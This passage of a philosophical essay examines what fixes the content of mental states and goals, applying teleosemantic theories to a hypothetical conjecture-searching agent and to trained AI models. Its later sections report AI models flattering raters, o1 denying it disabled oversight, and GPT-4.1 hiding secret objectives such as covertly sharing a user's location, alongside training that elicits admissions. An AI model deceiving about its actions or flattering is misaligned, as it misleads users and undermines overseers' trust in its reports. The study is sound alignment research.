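A frog flicks out its tongue at almost any small, dark thing that moves past its eyes. In a pond, such things are usually flies, so the frog gets fed. The frog also snaps at a lead pellet if an experimenter rolls one past it. A state of its visual system triggers the snap, and that state could mean "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". The frog is wrong about the pellet if the state means "fly" or "food", but right if it means "small, dark, moving thing", even though it gets nothing to eat.

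The philosopher Fred Dretske used another example in *Misrepresentation* (1986). Some ocean bacteria cannot survive in water that contains much oxygen. They have tiny internal magnets that align them with the Earth's magnetic field, and they swim along it. In the northern hemisphere, the field slopes downward toward magnetic north, so bacteria that swim north reach the seabed, where there is little oxygen. In the southern hemisphere, the field slopes upward toward the north, and the local bacteria swim south. If someone moves a bacterium to the other hemisphere, it still follows the field in its usual direction, which now takes it up to the surface, where the oxygen kills it. Either the bacterium was wrong about where the safe water was, or it was following the magnetic field and did so correctly.

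Food and safe water are the goals here, and the animal's own detectors respond only to surrogates.

### Why causes alone leave no room for error

The simplest theory of content is that a state is about whatever causes it. Both flies and pellets cause the frog's state, so on this theory the state is about flies or pellets, and the frog can't be wrong about a pellet. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the theory uses "or" to add the cause of every apparent mistake to what the state is about.

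People's thoughts raise the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who takes crumpled paper blowing down a street for a cat. On the causal theory, her thought was about cats or crumpled paper, which would mean she made no mistake. Even when no mistake is involved, a thought can be caused by something it isn't about. If a friend's talk about his childhood dog reminds her of her own cat, her thought is about the cat, not conversations about dogs. A defender of the theory could count only what causes a thought in good conditions, but would then have to explain what makes conditions good without simply defining them as those in which only cats cause thoughts about cats.

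Fodor's own solution was to ask which causes depend on which. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain it, a cleverly painted mule can make someone think "zebra", but only because zebras cause that thought too. Zebras would cause it even if painted mules didn't, so the thought is about zebras.

In the frog's case, this test favors the surrogate. Flies trigger the snap only because they are small, dark and moving, and other things with those features would trigger it even if there were no flies. By the same reasoning, M is about survival, because true conjectures activate it only by surviving the search.

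### What a state is for

Teleological theories start instead from what a state is for. The function of the heart is to pump blood. It also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so the pumping explains why we have hearts. On the most common account, a part's function is whatever effect led selection to preserve parts of that kind. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping but fails to perform it. Teleological theories explain mistakes similarly, as failures of a state or the system around it to do what it is for.

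In Dretske's version, a state indicates a condition if the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor as long as only visitors ring doorbells. If squirrels began to ring them too, a ring would no longer indicate a visitor. On this view, a state represents a condition if it came to control behavior because it indicated that condition. If circumstances later change, the state can occur without the condition and so be mistaken.

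Suppose engineers tested the conjecture agent only on conjectures that were either true or had a counterexample below one million, and kept the design because M indicated truth during the tests. Pólya's conjecture then looks like a clear case of error. But M also indicated survival during the tests, and it indicated truth only by doing so. Dretske recognized this difficulty with the bacterium. In its home waters, its magnet indicates both the direction of the field and the direction of safe water, so its function could be to indicate either.

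Dretske's answer was that a creature must be able to learn. If it can learn any number of new signs of the same condition, its state can't have the function of indicating a fixed list of signs, so the state is about the condition itself. The bacterium can't do this. A conjecture agent could if it learned to use proofs, then other people's counterexamples, then whatever methods came next, and its state M would be about truth. Barry Loewer objected that everyone's list of signs is finite because learning stops at death. Dretske could reply that the creature might have learned more, but content would then depend on what the creature would have done as well as on its history. He later dropped learning as a condition for having content at all, so the original problem remained for senses that work from birth.

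### What the users of a state need

Ruth Millikan's theory, which she set out in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), concerns the systems that act on a state. She calls them its consumers. They can be other animals, as with the alarm calls of monkeys. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains that what the listeners do determines what a call is about, namely the situation in which their response would help them survive. For the frog, Millikan's reasoning goes as follows:

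1. The frog's prey-catching system acts on the visual state, so it is the consumer.
2. Frogs have this system because it fed their ancestors.
3. It could feed them only if there was food where they snapped.
4. The state is therefore about food.

A snap at a pellet is then an error, and so is the transplanted bacterium's upward swim, because the system that steers it evolved because it led bacteria away from oxygen. For the conjecture agent, the consumer is the routine that lists whatever activates M. If the engineers kept this routine because it produced true entries, M is about truth, and its activation by Pólya's conjecture was an error. In each case, Millikan's theory implies that the internal state is about the goal, not the surrogate.

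Millikan's best argument is that the goal explains why the state exists. Catching small, dark, moving things would have done frogs no good if those things had not been food. The state doesn't have to be reliable. When a beaver slaps its tail, nearby beavers dive. A slap can be about danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because the habit of diving spread by helping beavers when the danger was real. An animal can also represent something it can't detect. A tortoise can't see that a plant is nutritious, but she thinks it can have a thought like "chow this way".

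But success often depends on more than food. A frog gained nothing from catching a fly if the fly was infected or a crow stood nearby, so critics argue that on Millikan's theory the frog's state should mean something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan can exclude gravity and oxygen, which the frog also needed, because she counts only conditions that vary with the state, but infections and crows vary too.

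Paul Pietroski raised a different objection in 1992 with a story about imaginary animals called kimu. They are color-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to look at something red. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents that there are fewer snorf in that direction, and the kimu don't see anything as red. Pietroski finds this implausible, because a kimu that has never met a snorf would run happily toward a red flag in the middle of a crowd of them. Millikan accepts the result, and Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to look at red flowers.

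The flag is a separating case, and the counterfactual account would agree with Pietroski that the kimu want to see red.

### What a detector responds to

On Karen Neander's theory, what a state is about depends on what the system that produces it has the function of responding to. Selection can favor a system for responding to something only if the system does respond to it. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutrition, so it can't have the function of responding to food. The frog's state is therefore about the substitute, small, dark, moving things, and the kimu's state is likewise about red.

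The frog's eyes also respond to light reflected from the fly, but the state isn't about light. Neander explains that selection favored responding to the light because it was a means of responding to the object, and not the other way around.

The same rule determines what "survival of the search" means for the conjecture agent, at least if the existence of a counterexample can count as a cause of what the program does. M responds to the program's report as a means of responding to whether there is a counterexample below one million. So M is about the numbers, not the report, and M is wrong if a hardware fault makes the program skip a counterexample. But M can't be about whether the conjecture is true, because nothing in the agent responds to a counterexample above one million.

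Neander's best argument comes from the science of vision, where researchers explain how an animal identifies objects by first explaining how it represents their visible features. If the frog's visual state meant only "food", it would leave out the features researchers need to explain how the frog finds its prey. Her theory also avoids overly specific contents, because the frog has never been sensitive to whether a fly was infected. The theory still allows for errors. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will snap at an experimenter's hand, which is an error because the hand is not small. But the theory also implies that a healthy frog makes no error when it snaps at a pellet, which many people find hard to accept.

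The theory covers only the senses and similar detectors. A thought about tomorrow can't have tomorrow as its cause, so some other theory has to explain it. Truth about infinitely many numbers may be a similar case. Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* compares Neander's theory with one in which a state is about whatever it has the function of varying with, whether or not that thing causes it. Under that second theory, M could be about truth if the engineers kept it because it was usually active for true conjectures and inactive for false ones.

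Philosophers still disagree about whether any of these theories works. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* describes a conversation in which three philosophers connected with Rutgers University said that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The post's author thought the theories had made important progress.

### The content of desires

A detector can be about one thing while the desire it serves is about another. The frog may see a small, dark, moving thing and snap because it wants food, so Neander could be right about what the frog sees without having shown what it wants. David Papineau's theory deals with desires directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a desire is for whatever effect led selection to favor it. A desire that evolved because it got people fed is a desire for food. If someone goes to the fridge because of that desire, the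 belief that helps cause the trip is that there is food in the fridge, since the trip will satisfy the desire only if there is.

This theory could make truth the conjecture agent's goal even if M is about survival. The agent stores a description of its target list. If the parts of that description determine its content, the agent wants conjectures that survive. But if the content depends on which effect led the engineers to keep the description, and that effect was lists of true conjectures, the agent wants true conjectures.

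However, the theory sometimes ascribes desires that people don't seem to have. Someone may want sex and not babies, although babies are a large part of why the desire evolved. A desire that nobody has had before has no history of selection, and a desire for rain tomorrow never helps bring rain. Papineau can say that we build such desires from concepts that got their content in older desires. But then he has to explain why the desire for food doesn't also get its content from the concepts that make it up.

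### The coin detector and Swampman

If content depends on history, two identical devices can have states with different contents. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), Dennett describes a coin detector in an American drinks machine. A quarter puts the detector into a state, Q, and the customer gets a drink. If a metal slug puts it into Q, the detector has made a mistake. Someone then moves the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is a coin that the detector can't distinguish from a quarter. If the new owner chose the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, Q now means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, even though nothing inside the detector has changed, and accepting an American quarter is a mistake.

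Dennett thinks what animals and people represent also depends on what their internal states are for. He holds that if two descriptions of a state's function are equally good, there is no further fact about what the state means. Many philosophers accept this for drinks machines but not for their own thoughts.

Suppose a group of users who never calculate past one million chose a copy of the conjecture agent for that purpose. M would then be about survival in their copy and truth in the original, but both agents would respond to Tanaka's number in the same way. So an observer can use content that depends on history to identify which entries are mistakes, even when it doesn't help predict what the agent will do.

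Donald Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987) describes the extreme case, in which particles in a swamp happen to form an exact duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks like Davidson, and none of Davidson's friends notice the difference. But Swampman has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so on a teleological theory his states have no functions or content, and he doesn't want anything even when he asks for coffee.

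Defenders of these theories reply that our intuitions about such a case are unreliable. Dretske imagines a storm in a junkyard that happens to assemble a copy of his old car, except that the needle of its fuel gauge doesn't move with the fuel. Nobody designed this gauge to do anything, so it hasn't failed at anything, even though we are tempted to call it broken. Others compare content to water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical makeup wouldn't be water, even if everyone called it that. Similarly, what Swampman has might only resemble desire.

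These replies are more convincing for functions than for goals. We use goals partly to predict what someone will do, and predictions based on Davidson's desires would work just as well for Swampman. The replies also face a difficulty if, as many philosophers think, consciousness depends only on the present state of the body. Swampman could then have a sensation of red, and it is hard to see how he could have one without it seeming to him that something is red. A state in which something seems red already has content.

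### Plus and quus

Kripke gave an argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that applies to both histories and dispositions. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A skeptic suggests that what she had always meant by "plus" was a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

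If she meant quus, she should have answered 5. All her past answers fit both functions.

She could reply that she was always disposed to answer 125, even before anyone asked. This rules out quus, but Kripke argues that dispositions are not enough in general. They are finite, because some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so they also fit a function that agrees with addition for every pair of numbers she could handle and differs only for larger ones. Her dispositions also include errors, which raises the disjunction problem again. If she tends to forget to carry when tired, and her dispositions determine what she means, then she means a function that gives those answers, so they are not errors.

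Finiteness matters even more for the conjecture agent, because truth concerns every whole number. Let N be larger than any number the agent could ever process. Showing the agent a number can't distinguish wanting true conjectures from wanting conjectures with no counterexample below N. An indirect proof like Haselgrove's could distinguish these goals if it showed that a conjecture fails somewhere above N. But the agent can't follow proofs of unlimited length either, so the skeptic can propose another rival goal, such as wanting conjectures that no proof the agent could follow would refute.

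A common reply is that what the woman means depends on how she would answer under idealized conditions, with unlimited time and memory and no slips. Kripke objects that nobody knows what she would do with a brain large enough for such numbers, and she might go mad. If we stipulate that the larger brain would let her carry out her intention correctly, we must already know whether she intended to add. Fodor responded in *A Theory of Content* (1990) that scientists idealize all the time. Physicists use the ideal gas law without knowing everything that would happen if gases were ideal.

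The comparison helps with some errors. We can often identify someone's slip without first deciding which function she means, because she makes it when she is tired and corrects it when she checks her work. The comparison helps less with very large numbers. Physicists can describe an ideal gas, in which molecules take up no room, without mentioning the results the gas law predicts, but it is hard to describe the right kind of enlarged brain without mentioning the answers it should give.

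In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), Millikan looked for a solution in a behavior's history. Male hoverflies catch females by turning in response to how the female's image moves across the eye. We could describe them as following this rule except at some speed that no hoverfly has ever met. But the exception never helped any hoverfly mate, so it doesn't help explain why the behavior evolved. For the same reason, a limit at N doesn't help explain why the engineers kept the conjecture agent. A skeptic can answer that what happens above N doesn't help explain it either. The choice then depends on whether "no counterexample" is a better explanation than "no counterexample below N" because it is simpler and more natural, as Lewis would say it is.

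### Goals and functions in biology

Millikan and Neander disagree partly about what we want content to explain. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, asks whether biologists who ascribe goals are stating facts, projecting human traits onto organisms, or using a helpful fiction. He finds that the answer depends on the kind of ascription.

Evolutionary biologists often treat a behavior's function as if it were the animal's goal. They may say that female rats kill their malformed young because they don't want to waste resources on them. This explains why the behavior evolved and makes no claim about what the rat thinks. Okasha considers such talk of goals more than a figure of speech, because it assumes that the animal's traits all serve one overall purpose, survival and reproduction. That assumption fails, for example, when a parasite called the liver fluke infects an ant. The ant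 climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The climb serves the parasite, while most of the ant's other behavior still serves the ant. When biologists equate goals with functions in this way, a frog's goal is to get food, whatever its visual state is about.

Researchers who study animal minds make a stronger claim, that behavior comes from internal states like beliefs and desires. Anthony Dickinson tests this by training a rat to press a lever for food and then making the food unattractive. If the rat still presses the lever, it is acting from habit. Okasha thinks some animals have goals in this sense but warns that simple rules can look like planning. For example, the *Portia* spider finds its way around obstacles to reach its prey, even when it loses sight of the prey on the way. Experiments show that it follows a rule about horizontal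 lines in its field of vision rather than planning the route.

The function and goal of a single behavior can also differ. Larry Wright's 1973 example is freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. Experiments with artificial lights show that they move to keep the light around them constant, which Wright called their goal. He thought the function was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha says the benefit is more likely avoiding predators, but he accepts that function and goal can differ. Wright therefore used "goal" for the surrogate condition that guides the behavior, here constant light, and "function" for the benefit that explains it.

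Okasha doubts that observable behavior can show what all goal-directed processes have in common, because the same behavior fits too many different goals. An account based on behavior also can't easily explain how a salmon can be heading for its home stream after the stream has dried up. He thinks the most promising alternative is to appeal to an inner representation of the goal, which again requires a theory of what such a representation is about.

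### What training selects for

Training can do for a language model what natural selection does for the frog. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives the model's states functions, because it preserves weights that reduce the model's errors and changes those that increase them. Unlike mutations, the changes made in training aren't random, but they don't think this matters for teleological theories, since natural selection and training both provide a standard for normal and abnormal performance.

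Something can have a function without having a goal, as the heart does. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning can give a whole system goals, while supervised learning only gives the system's parts functions. In supervised learning, the system gets the correct answer for each input, and its answers don't affect which input comes next. AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts images into 1,000 categories, learned this way. In reinforcement learning, the system's actions change its situation, and it learns to value actions for what they lead to.

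A standard method called Q-learning shows how this works. The system estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the new state and a′ is the best action available there. Suppose one action earns 1 point and ends the game, while another earns nothing but leads to a state where the next action earns 10. Once the system has learned that the later action is worth 10, the formula for the action leading to it gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 if γ is 0.9 and its estimate was 0. The estimate rises, and the system comes to prefer this action to the immediate point. It now acts for the sake of a later result, which Butlin regards as essential to having a goal.

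By this standard, the conjecture agent as first described has no goal, because it learned nothing. If engineers trained it by telling it after each conjecture whether that conjecture belonged on its list, it would be like AlexNet, with the function of producing correct lists but no goal. It could have a goal if it earned rewards over a long session and learned to spend time early in the session improving a search method that earned more reward later.

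For Butlin, agency depends on a system's history, and he accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first. He also denies that a system trained by supervised learning to copy an agent would be one, even if it behaved identically. This denial is less convincing if the copy learned to predict and compare outcomes internally, since it would then meet the representational account's conditions for having a goal. He holds that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, for the same reason that AlexNet lacks goals. Developers now train many models further with reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps, which comes closer to meeting his condition.

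On Butlin's account, such training produces the goal of greater reward over time. But the training signal may not reward what the designers want. Suppose engineers reward the conjecture agent for each entry that mathematicians have independently proved and penalize it for each one they have refuted. Training then selects for true entries. If the engineers instead score entries by running the same search up to one million, training selects for entries that survive the search, even if the engineers wanted true ones. Millikan's theory would then make M about survival as well, because survival is all the agent needed to succeed. So her theory identifies the goal behind an agent's surrogate, but if the training signal is itself a surrogate for what the designers want, the theory doesn't identify what they want.

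In the CoinRun experiment, only touching the coin earned a reward in training, so reaching the wall beside it was a side effect, like the thump of the heart. On a theory like Millikan's, states that guided the agent successfully should be about where the coin was, and an agent that later ran past the coin was making a mistake. On Neander's theory, a state can be about the coin only if the network was sensitive to the coin. The critic's estimates did not noticeably depend on the coin, so they, at least, were probably not about it.

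On Neander's theory, the channels that tracked the cheese in the maze network are about the cheese in the simulated maze, because the network responded to the picture of the maze as a means of responding to where the cheese was. On Millikan's theory, they are about where a reward is available, because moving toward the cheese helped during training only when it led to a reward. If experimenters left the cheese in the maze but stopped rewarding the network for reaching it, the channels would be accurate on Neander's theory and inaccurate on Millikan's.

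Training a language model on people's ratings selects for answers they rate highly. If raters sometimes prefer flattery to accuracy, states that produce flattery have a function too, and the model isn't malfunctioning when it flatters. The ratings explain why these states survived training. The designers may have intended the model to be accurate, and artifacts can get functions from their makers' intentions, but that intention explains why the training took place, not why these states survived it. The designers' intention can play a more direct part in the model's history if they test several trained versions, discard those that flatter and release the most accurate. Accuracy then helps explain why that version is in use, although it may still have states that produce flattery if the tests missed them.

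## What the agent would endorse on reflection

On the reflective account, an agent's real goal is the one it would affirm if it had full information and thought clearly. A doctor who treats a patient just to improve a number before her hospital publishes its results might say, on a calmer day, that she really wants healthy patients. On this account, her calm days count for more than the others because she can judge her own motives then. It was hard to explain why they should count for more on the counterfactual account.

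The account applies only to agents that can think about their goals, so it doesn't cover the conjecture agent as first described. Suppose engineers enable the planning version to reconsider how it chooses its entries, and someone tells it about Pólya's conjecture and Haselgrove's proof. If it wants truth, it should revise its test, for example by accepting proofs or searching further. If it wants survival, it should endorse the search, because neither the conjecture nor the proof shows that the search is wrong about which conjectures survive.

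But an agent can choose between tests without judging its goals. Philosophers usually use "reflection" to mean something more demanding than this, and much of their writing about it concerns what is good for an agent rather than what the agent wants now.

### Frankfurt on wanting a desire to win

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982) distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have some other desire. Frankfurt is mainly interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves them to act.

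Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who have the same craving and always give in to it. Both may also want to refrain. The unwilling addict wants his desire to refrain to win, so he can sensibly say that the force making him take the drug is not his own. The other addict doesn't care which desire wins. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, a term he also applies to very young children and all nonhuman animals with desires.

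A second-order volition is a state that an agent has now, so Frankfurt's theory applies directly to the question of which goal the agent has. Suppose the conjecture agent wants true entries but also likes survivors, and this liking usually determines what it lists. If the agent wants its desire for truth to determine what it lists instead, Frankfurt would say that it identifies with that desire. We could then say that truth is its real goal, although survival guides most of its choices.

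But in Frankfurt's view, the unwilling addict has both the desire to take the drug and the desire not to, and an observer who wants to predict what the addict will do should base the prediction on the craving. Wantons, who don't care which of their desires they act on, have desires too, and some of them reason carefully about how to satisfy them. An agent can therefore have a goal that it doesn't endorse. Endorsement can at most show which of an agent's goals is most fully its own.

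Some second-order desires don't show that the agent has the first-order desire. Frankfurt describes a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel their desire for the drug, to understand them better, but has no wish to take it. Similarly, an agent may wish that it cared about truth when it doesn't yet. But someone with a second-order volition wants a desire to move them to act, so they must already have that desire.

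Watson objects that higher-order desires are just more desires and have no special authority. If a first-order desire needs the approval of a second-order one, the second-order desire seems to need the approval of a third, and so on. Frankfurt replies that a decisive commitment ends the series. Someone who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work has no further question to ask about it. This explains why he stops asking, but it suggests that the authority comes from his commitment, not the order of the desire. Engineers could give the conjecture agent a state that approves of whichever desire is strongest, and this would hardly make that desire more its own. Watson also points out that the citizens of *Brave New World* might approve of the desires they act on only because of indoctrination.

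### Lewis on what is valuable

David Lewis used reflection differently in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a symposium with Michael Smith and Mark Johnston. He proposed that something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to mean wanting to want it, and he took conditions to be ideal when we can imagine the thing as fully as possible.

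As Smith remarks in his contribution, Lewis is analyzing what it is for something to be a value in general. The test concerns what "we" would value, and the conjecture agent may not be one of us. If people would want to want a list of true conjectures once they fully understood what it would be like, then such a list is a value, even if the agent cares only about survival. Lewis had a separate theory, the one about Karl, to explain what makes it true that someone wants something.

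### Brandt and Railton on what is good for an agent

Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires that a person already has. According to Loeb (1995), Brandt regards a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which means roughly "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor deciding whether to take a job in Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new job after such therapy. The professor may learn from the answer what he has good reason to choose. But a desire that therapy would remove is still one of his desires, and it may be why he stays at Harvard.

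Peter Railton's account separates wanting from benefiting even more clearly. *Moral Realism* (1986, reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, 2003) describes a traveler called Lonnie who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and reasons without mistakes. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie. Railton thinks facts about Lonnie, such as his dehydration and his tastes, make this true, rather than the wishes of Lonnie-Plus.

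Railton's explanation of what happens next requires that Lonnie doesn't yet want clear fluids. He would already want them if the wishes of Lonnie-Plus also determined what he wants. Another traveler, Tad, is just as dehydrated, but he wants clear fluids, drinks them and recovers. Both men act on their wants, and Tad does better because his wants fit his interests. Lonnie eventually drinks several bottles of 7-Up, mostly because the brand is familiar, and feels better. After more trips like this, he comes to want clear fluids when he is ill. Railton describes this as a change in Lonnie's desires, not the discovery of a desire he had all along.

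Someone could reply that Lonnie's final goal was always to feel better and that he wanted milk only as a means, so full information would correct his belief about the means and leave his final goal unchanged. This is plausible, and idealization does help with ascription in such cases. But new information can also create desires. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a person who has no desire for pineapple but would love it after tasting it. Tasting it would show that pineapple is good for this person, but not that they had wanted it before. If the conjecture agent would endorse truth once it knew all the facts, an observer still has to find out whether those facts would correct its beliefs about the search or give it a new desire for truth.

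### Whether there is one ideal viewpoint

An agent might have no single fully informed viewpoint. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that the full-information approach is unworkable, and Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) also criticizes it. Rosati considers people choosing between a religious life and a secular one, or between the arts and business. Each choice would make them a different person with different loves and hates, so it is unclear from whose point of view they should compare the two lives. An ideal adviser would have to know what each life is like, but some of this knowledge can't be combined. For example, someone who has lived in a large city can no longer experience life in a remote village the way someone who has known nothing else does.

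Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, notes that she requires a person's good to connect with what that person cares about. According to Murphy's (1999) summary, Rosati also argues that learning enough to assess every way of life would change someone so much that the informed self's desires would have no authority over the actual person. Her objection is to a theory of what is good for someone, but it is even stronger against the reflective account of goals, because if full information would turn an agent into a very different one, the second agent's endorsements are poor evidence of what the first one wants.

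Rosati also argues that full-information accounts identify people with their current motives and so can't help them decide what kind of person to be, because their ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among their motives, so the idealized self can take them into account. This reply works best for people whose ideals are already settled, because information may change ideals too.

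The conjecture agent avoids some of these difficulties, since it can learn about numbers from calculations and proofs without living another life. But what it endorses may still depend on the order in which it learns things. Suppose it adjusts its goals in response to arguments. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to truth, with the rest going to survival, and suppose it endorses whichever has more weight. It starts at 0.5. An argument for truth moves w 60 percent of the way to 1, and an argument for survival moves it 60 percent of the way to 0:

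truth first: 0.5 → 0.8 → 0.32

survival first: 0.5 → 0.2 → 0.68

The agent hears the same two arguments either way, but it endorses survival in one case and truth in the other.

One remedy is to vary the order of the arguments. Sobel describes how a careful tester would find out which flavor of ice cream a person likes best. The tester would make sure the person was equally hungry at each tasting, have them clean their palate between tastes, and change the order from one trial to the next. Engineers could similarly give the arguments to several copies of the conjecture agent in different orders and count only a goal that every copy endorsed. When the copies disagree, as they would here, a defender of the reflective account can say that the agent had no settled goal. That reply is consistent, but it may mean that many agents have no settled goal.

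The disagreement is also a reason to doubt that the arguments only inform the agent. An agent that updates its beliefs correctly, by Bayes' rule, reaches the same final belief whether it sees two pieces of evidence in one order or the other. When the order of the arguments affects what the agent endorses, either it has reasoned badly or the arguments have changed what it cares about.

### Whether reflection finds a goal or makes one

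The philosopher David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) why anyone should prefer idealized desires to actual ones. Sobel explains Enoch's challenge with the example of a watch. It makes sense to replace a weak battery because there is a correct time, and a watch with a good battery shows it more reliably. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to replace the battery. Enoch argues that idealizing a person's desires likewise makes sense only if there are already facts about what is good for that person. But most philosophers who idealize desires think the idealized desires themselves make things good.

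Sobel answers that the purpose of idealization is instead to give people an accurate idea of their options, so that their desires concern those options as they really are. The ice cream tester doesn't assume that there is a correct flavor for the results to match. This is a reasonable defense of the claim that informed desires determine what is good for someone, since a person who dislikes pineapple only as they imagine it hasn't yet responded to pineapple itself.

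The defense doesn't work as well for goal ascription. An agent's present goal already exists, so reflection can be like replacing the battery in the watch, in that it may help the agent find out what it wants. In that case, some other fact makes this the agent's goal, and reflection only provides evidence of it. If the endorsement itself makes something the agent's goal, then the conjecture agent's present goal depends on a conclusion that it may never reach and that the process of reflection may shape.

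A defender of this view can say that the agent is already disposed to endorse truth, so the relevant fact is about the agent as it is now. But reflection might create the concern for truth that it seems to reveal, just as a test might make a dead wire live.

Reflection may also do a bit of both. A doctor may never have asked herself how much discomfort a small improvement in a patient's health is worth. When she thinks about it, she may settle on an answer that fits her earlier concern for patients but doesn't follow from it. Her goal is then more exact than before, but it would be unfair to use her new answer to judge which of her past decisions were mistakes by her own standard.

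### What an agent says about its goal

An avowal is a statement an agent makes now about what it wants, while an idealized endorsement is an attitude it would have under conditions that may never arise. A doctor may say that she wants only good test results, although she would reject that goal if she thought about it. Or she may say that she wants healthy patients because her employer expects her to say so.

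People can also be wrong about their own desires. Frankfurt accepts that someone may want something without knowing it, or even while believing that he doesn't want it. The words an artificial agent uses to describe itself may also come from someone else. If the conjecture agent learned to describe itself from a manual its users wrote, its statement "I want true conjectures" may show only what they put in it.

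Language models sometimes deny what they have done. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, cite an earlier experiment in which OpenAI's model o1 usually kept denying that it had taken a harmful action, such as disabling oversight. They tried to make a model's statements more reliable by training it to admit factual mistakes. Their training set paired each of 385 high-school-level questions with a correct answer in one example and a false answer in another. In each example, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the reply was honest. From these 770 examples, none of which mentioned a hidden objective, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 learned both to make occasional mistakes and to admit them.

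Li and colleagues then gave the model longer tasks with a second objective that it had to keep secret. In one, it booked travel for visitors but had to use only American Airlines, although this was far more expensive. In another, it organized a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Afterward, Li and colleagues asked the model about its objectives. They measured detection with the F1 score,

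F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where recall is the share of hidden objectives that the model admits to and precision is the share of its admissions that are correct. The original GPT-4.1 denied having a hidden objective every time and scored 0. The trained version scored 0.98. With further questions, Li and colleagues recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the details of the hidden objective, depending on the task, and none from the original.

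The original model would have denied having a hidden objective whether or not it had one, so its denials are not evidence. The trained model's admissions are evidence, because it admitted to a hidden objective in at most 1 percent of the cases where it had none. If it also admitted to one in 97 percent of the cases where it had one, an admission would be at least 97 times as likely when it had a hidden objective as when it didn't.

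However, Li and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the hidden objective was in the model's instructions, whether or not the model had carried it out. The model could therefore answer correctly by reporting what it had read, without examining its own goals. In another experiment, they questioned the trained version about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out. It detected hidden objectives almost as well as it had for its own tasks, although it recovered fewer details, so it apparently didn't need to have pursued an objective itself to report it.

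The training also made the model less likely to follow its standing instructions when they conflicted with a user's request, from 72 percent of the time to 61 percent. Some of its admissions may therefore have occurred because it was less likely to follow the order to keep the objective secret. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause.

A further experiment suggests that the training did encourage the model to report what it believed. Li and colleagues used difficult questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same answer. When they trained the model to call its wrong answers false, it mostly stopped admitting to hidden objectives in later tests. When they trained it to call those answers true, as it apparently believed, much of the effect came back. But a sincere report can still be mistaken, as the model's answers to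 these questions were.

How someone asks can also affect what a model says. Li and colleagues began an answer for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, with the words "My secret objective is", and Claude went on to reveal every detail of its hidden objective. When its instructions also included a harmless false objective to give if questioned, it mentioned the false one in at least 97 percent of trials, and in three of the four tasks it revealed much less of the real one.

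After the training, GPT-4.1 completed its hidden objectives about as often as before, and admitted them only when asked. Its admissions also don't show whether it would endorse or reject those objectives if it thought about them with full information.

Li and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to objectives that a model acquires in training, because the model may be unable to put them into words. They cite some evidence that models can describe what they have learned, an experiment by Jan Betley and others in which models trained to write insecure code could say that their code was insecure. But this describes the models' behavior, not their goal. The conjecture agent could likewise report that it lists conjectures that survive its search, and this would be true whether its goal was to list true conjectures or just ones that survive. It would be more useful to ask the agent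 what it would do if it learned that a conjecture on its list had a counterexample above one million. Its answer would still be only a claim about itself, but a user could check it by giving the agent Tanaka's number and seeing what it does.

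## Goals whose attainment cannot be checked

A goal is uncheckable if the agent has no procedure for confirming that it has attained it. Producing a list of only true conjectures about whole numbers is such a goal, because no program can decide every conjecture of this kind. The agent may discover that an entry is false, but it has no general way to confirm that all the entries are true. Several philosophers have argued that truth can't be a goal because people can't confirm that they have attained it, and that those who say they want the truth can only be pursuing something more modest, such as beliefs they can justify.

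### The argument against truth as a goal

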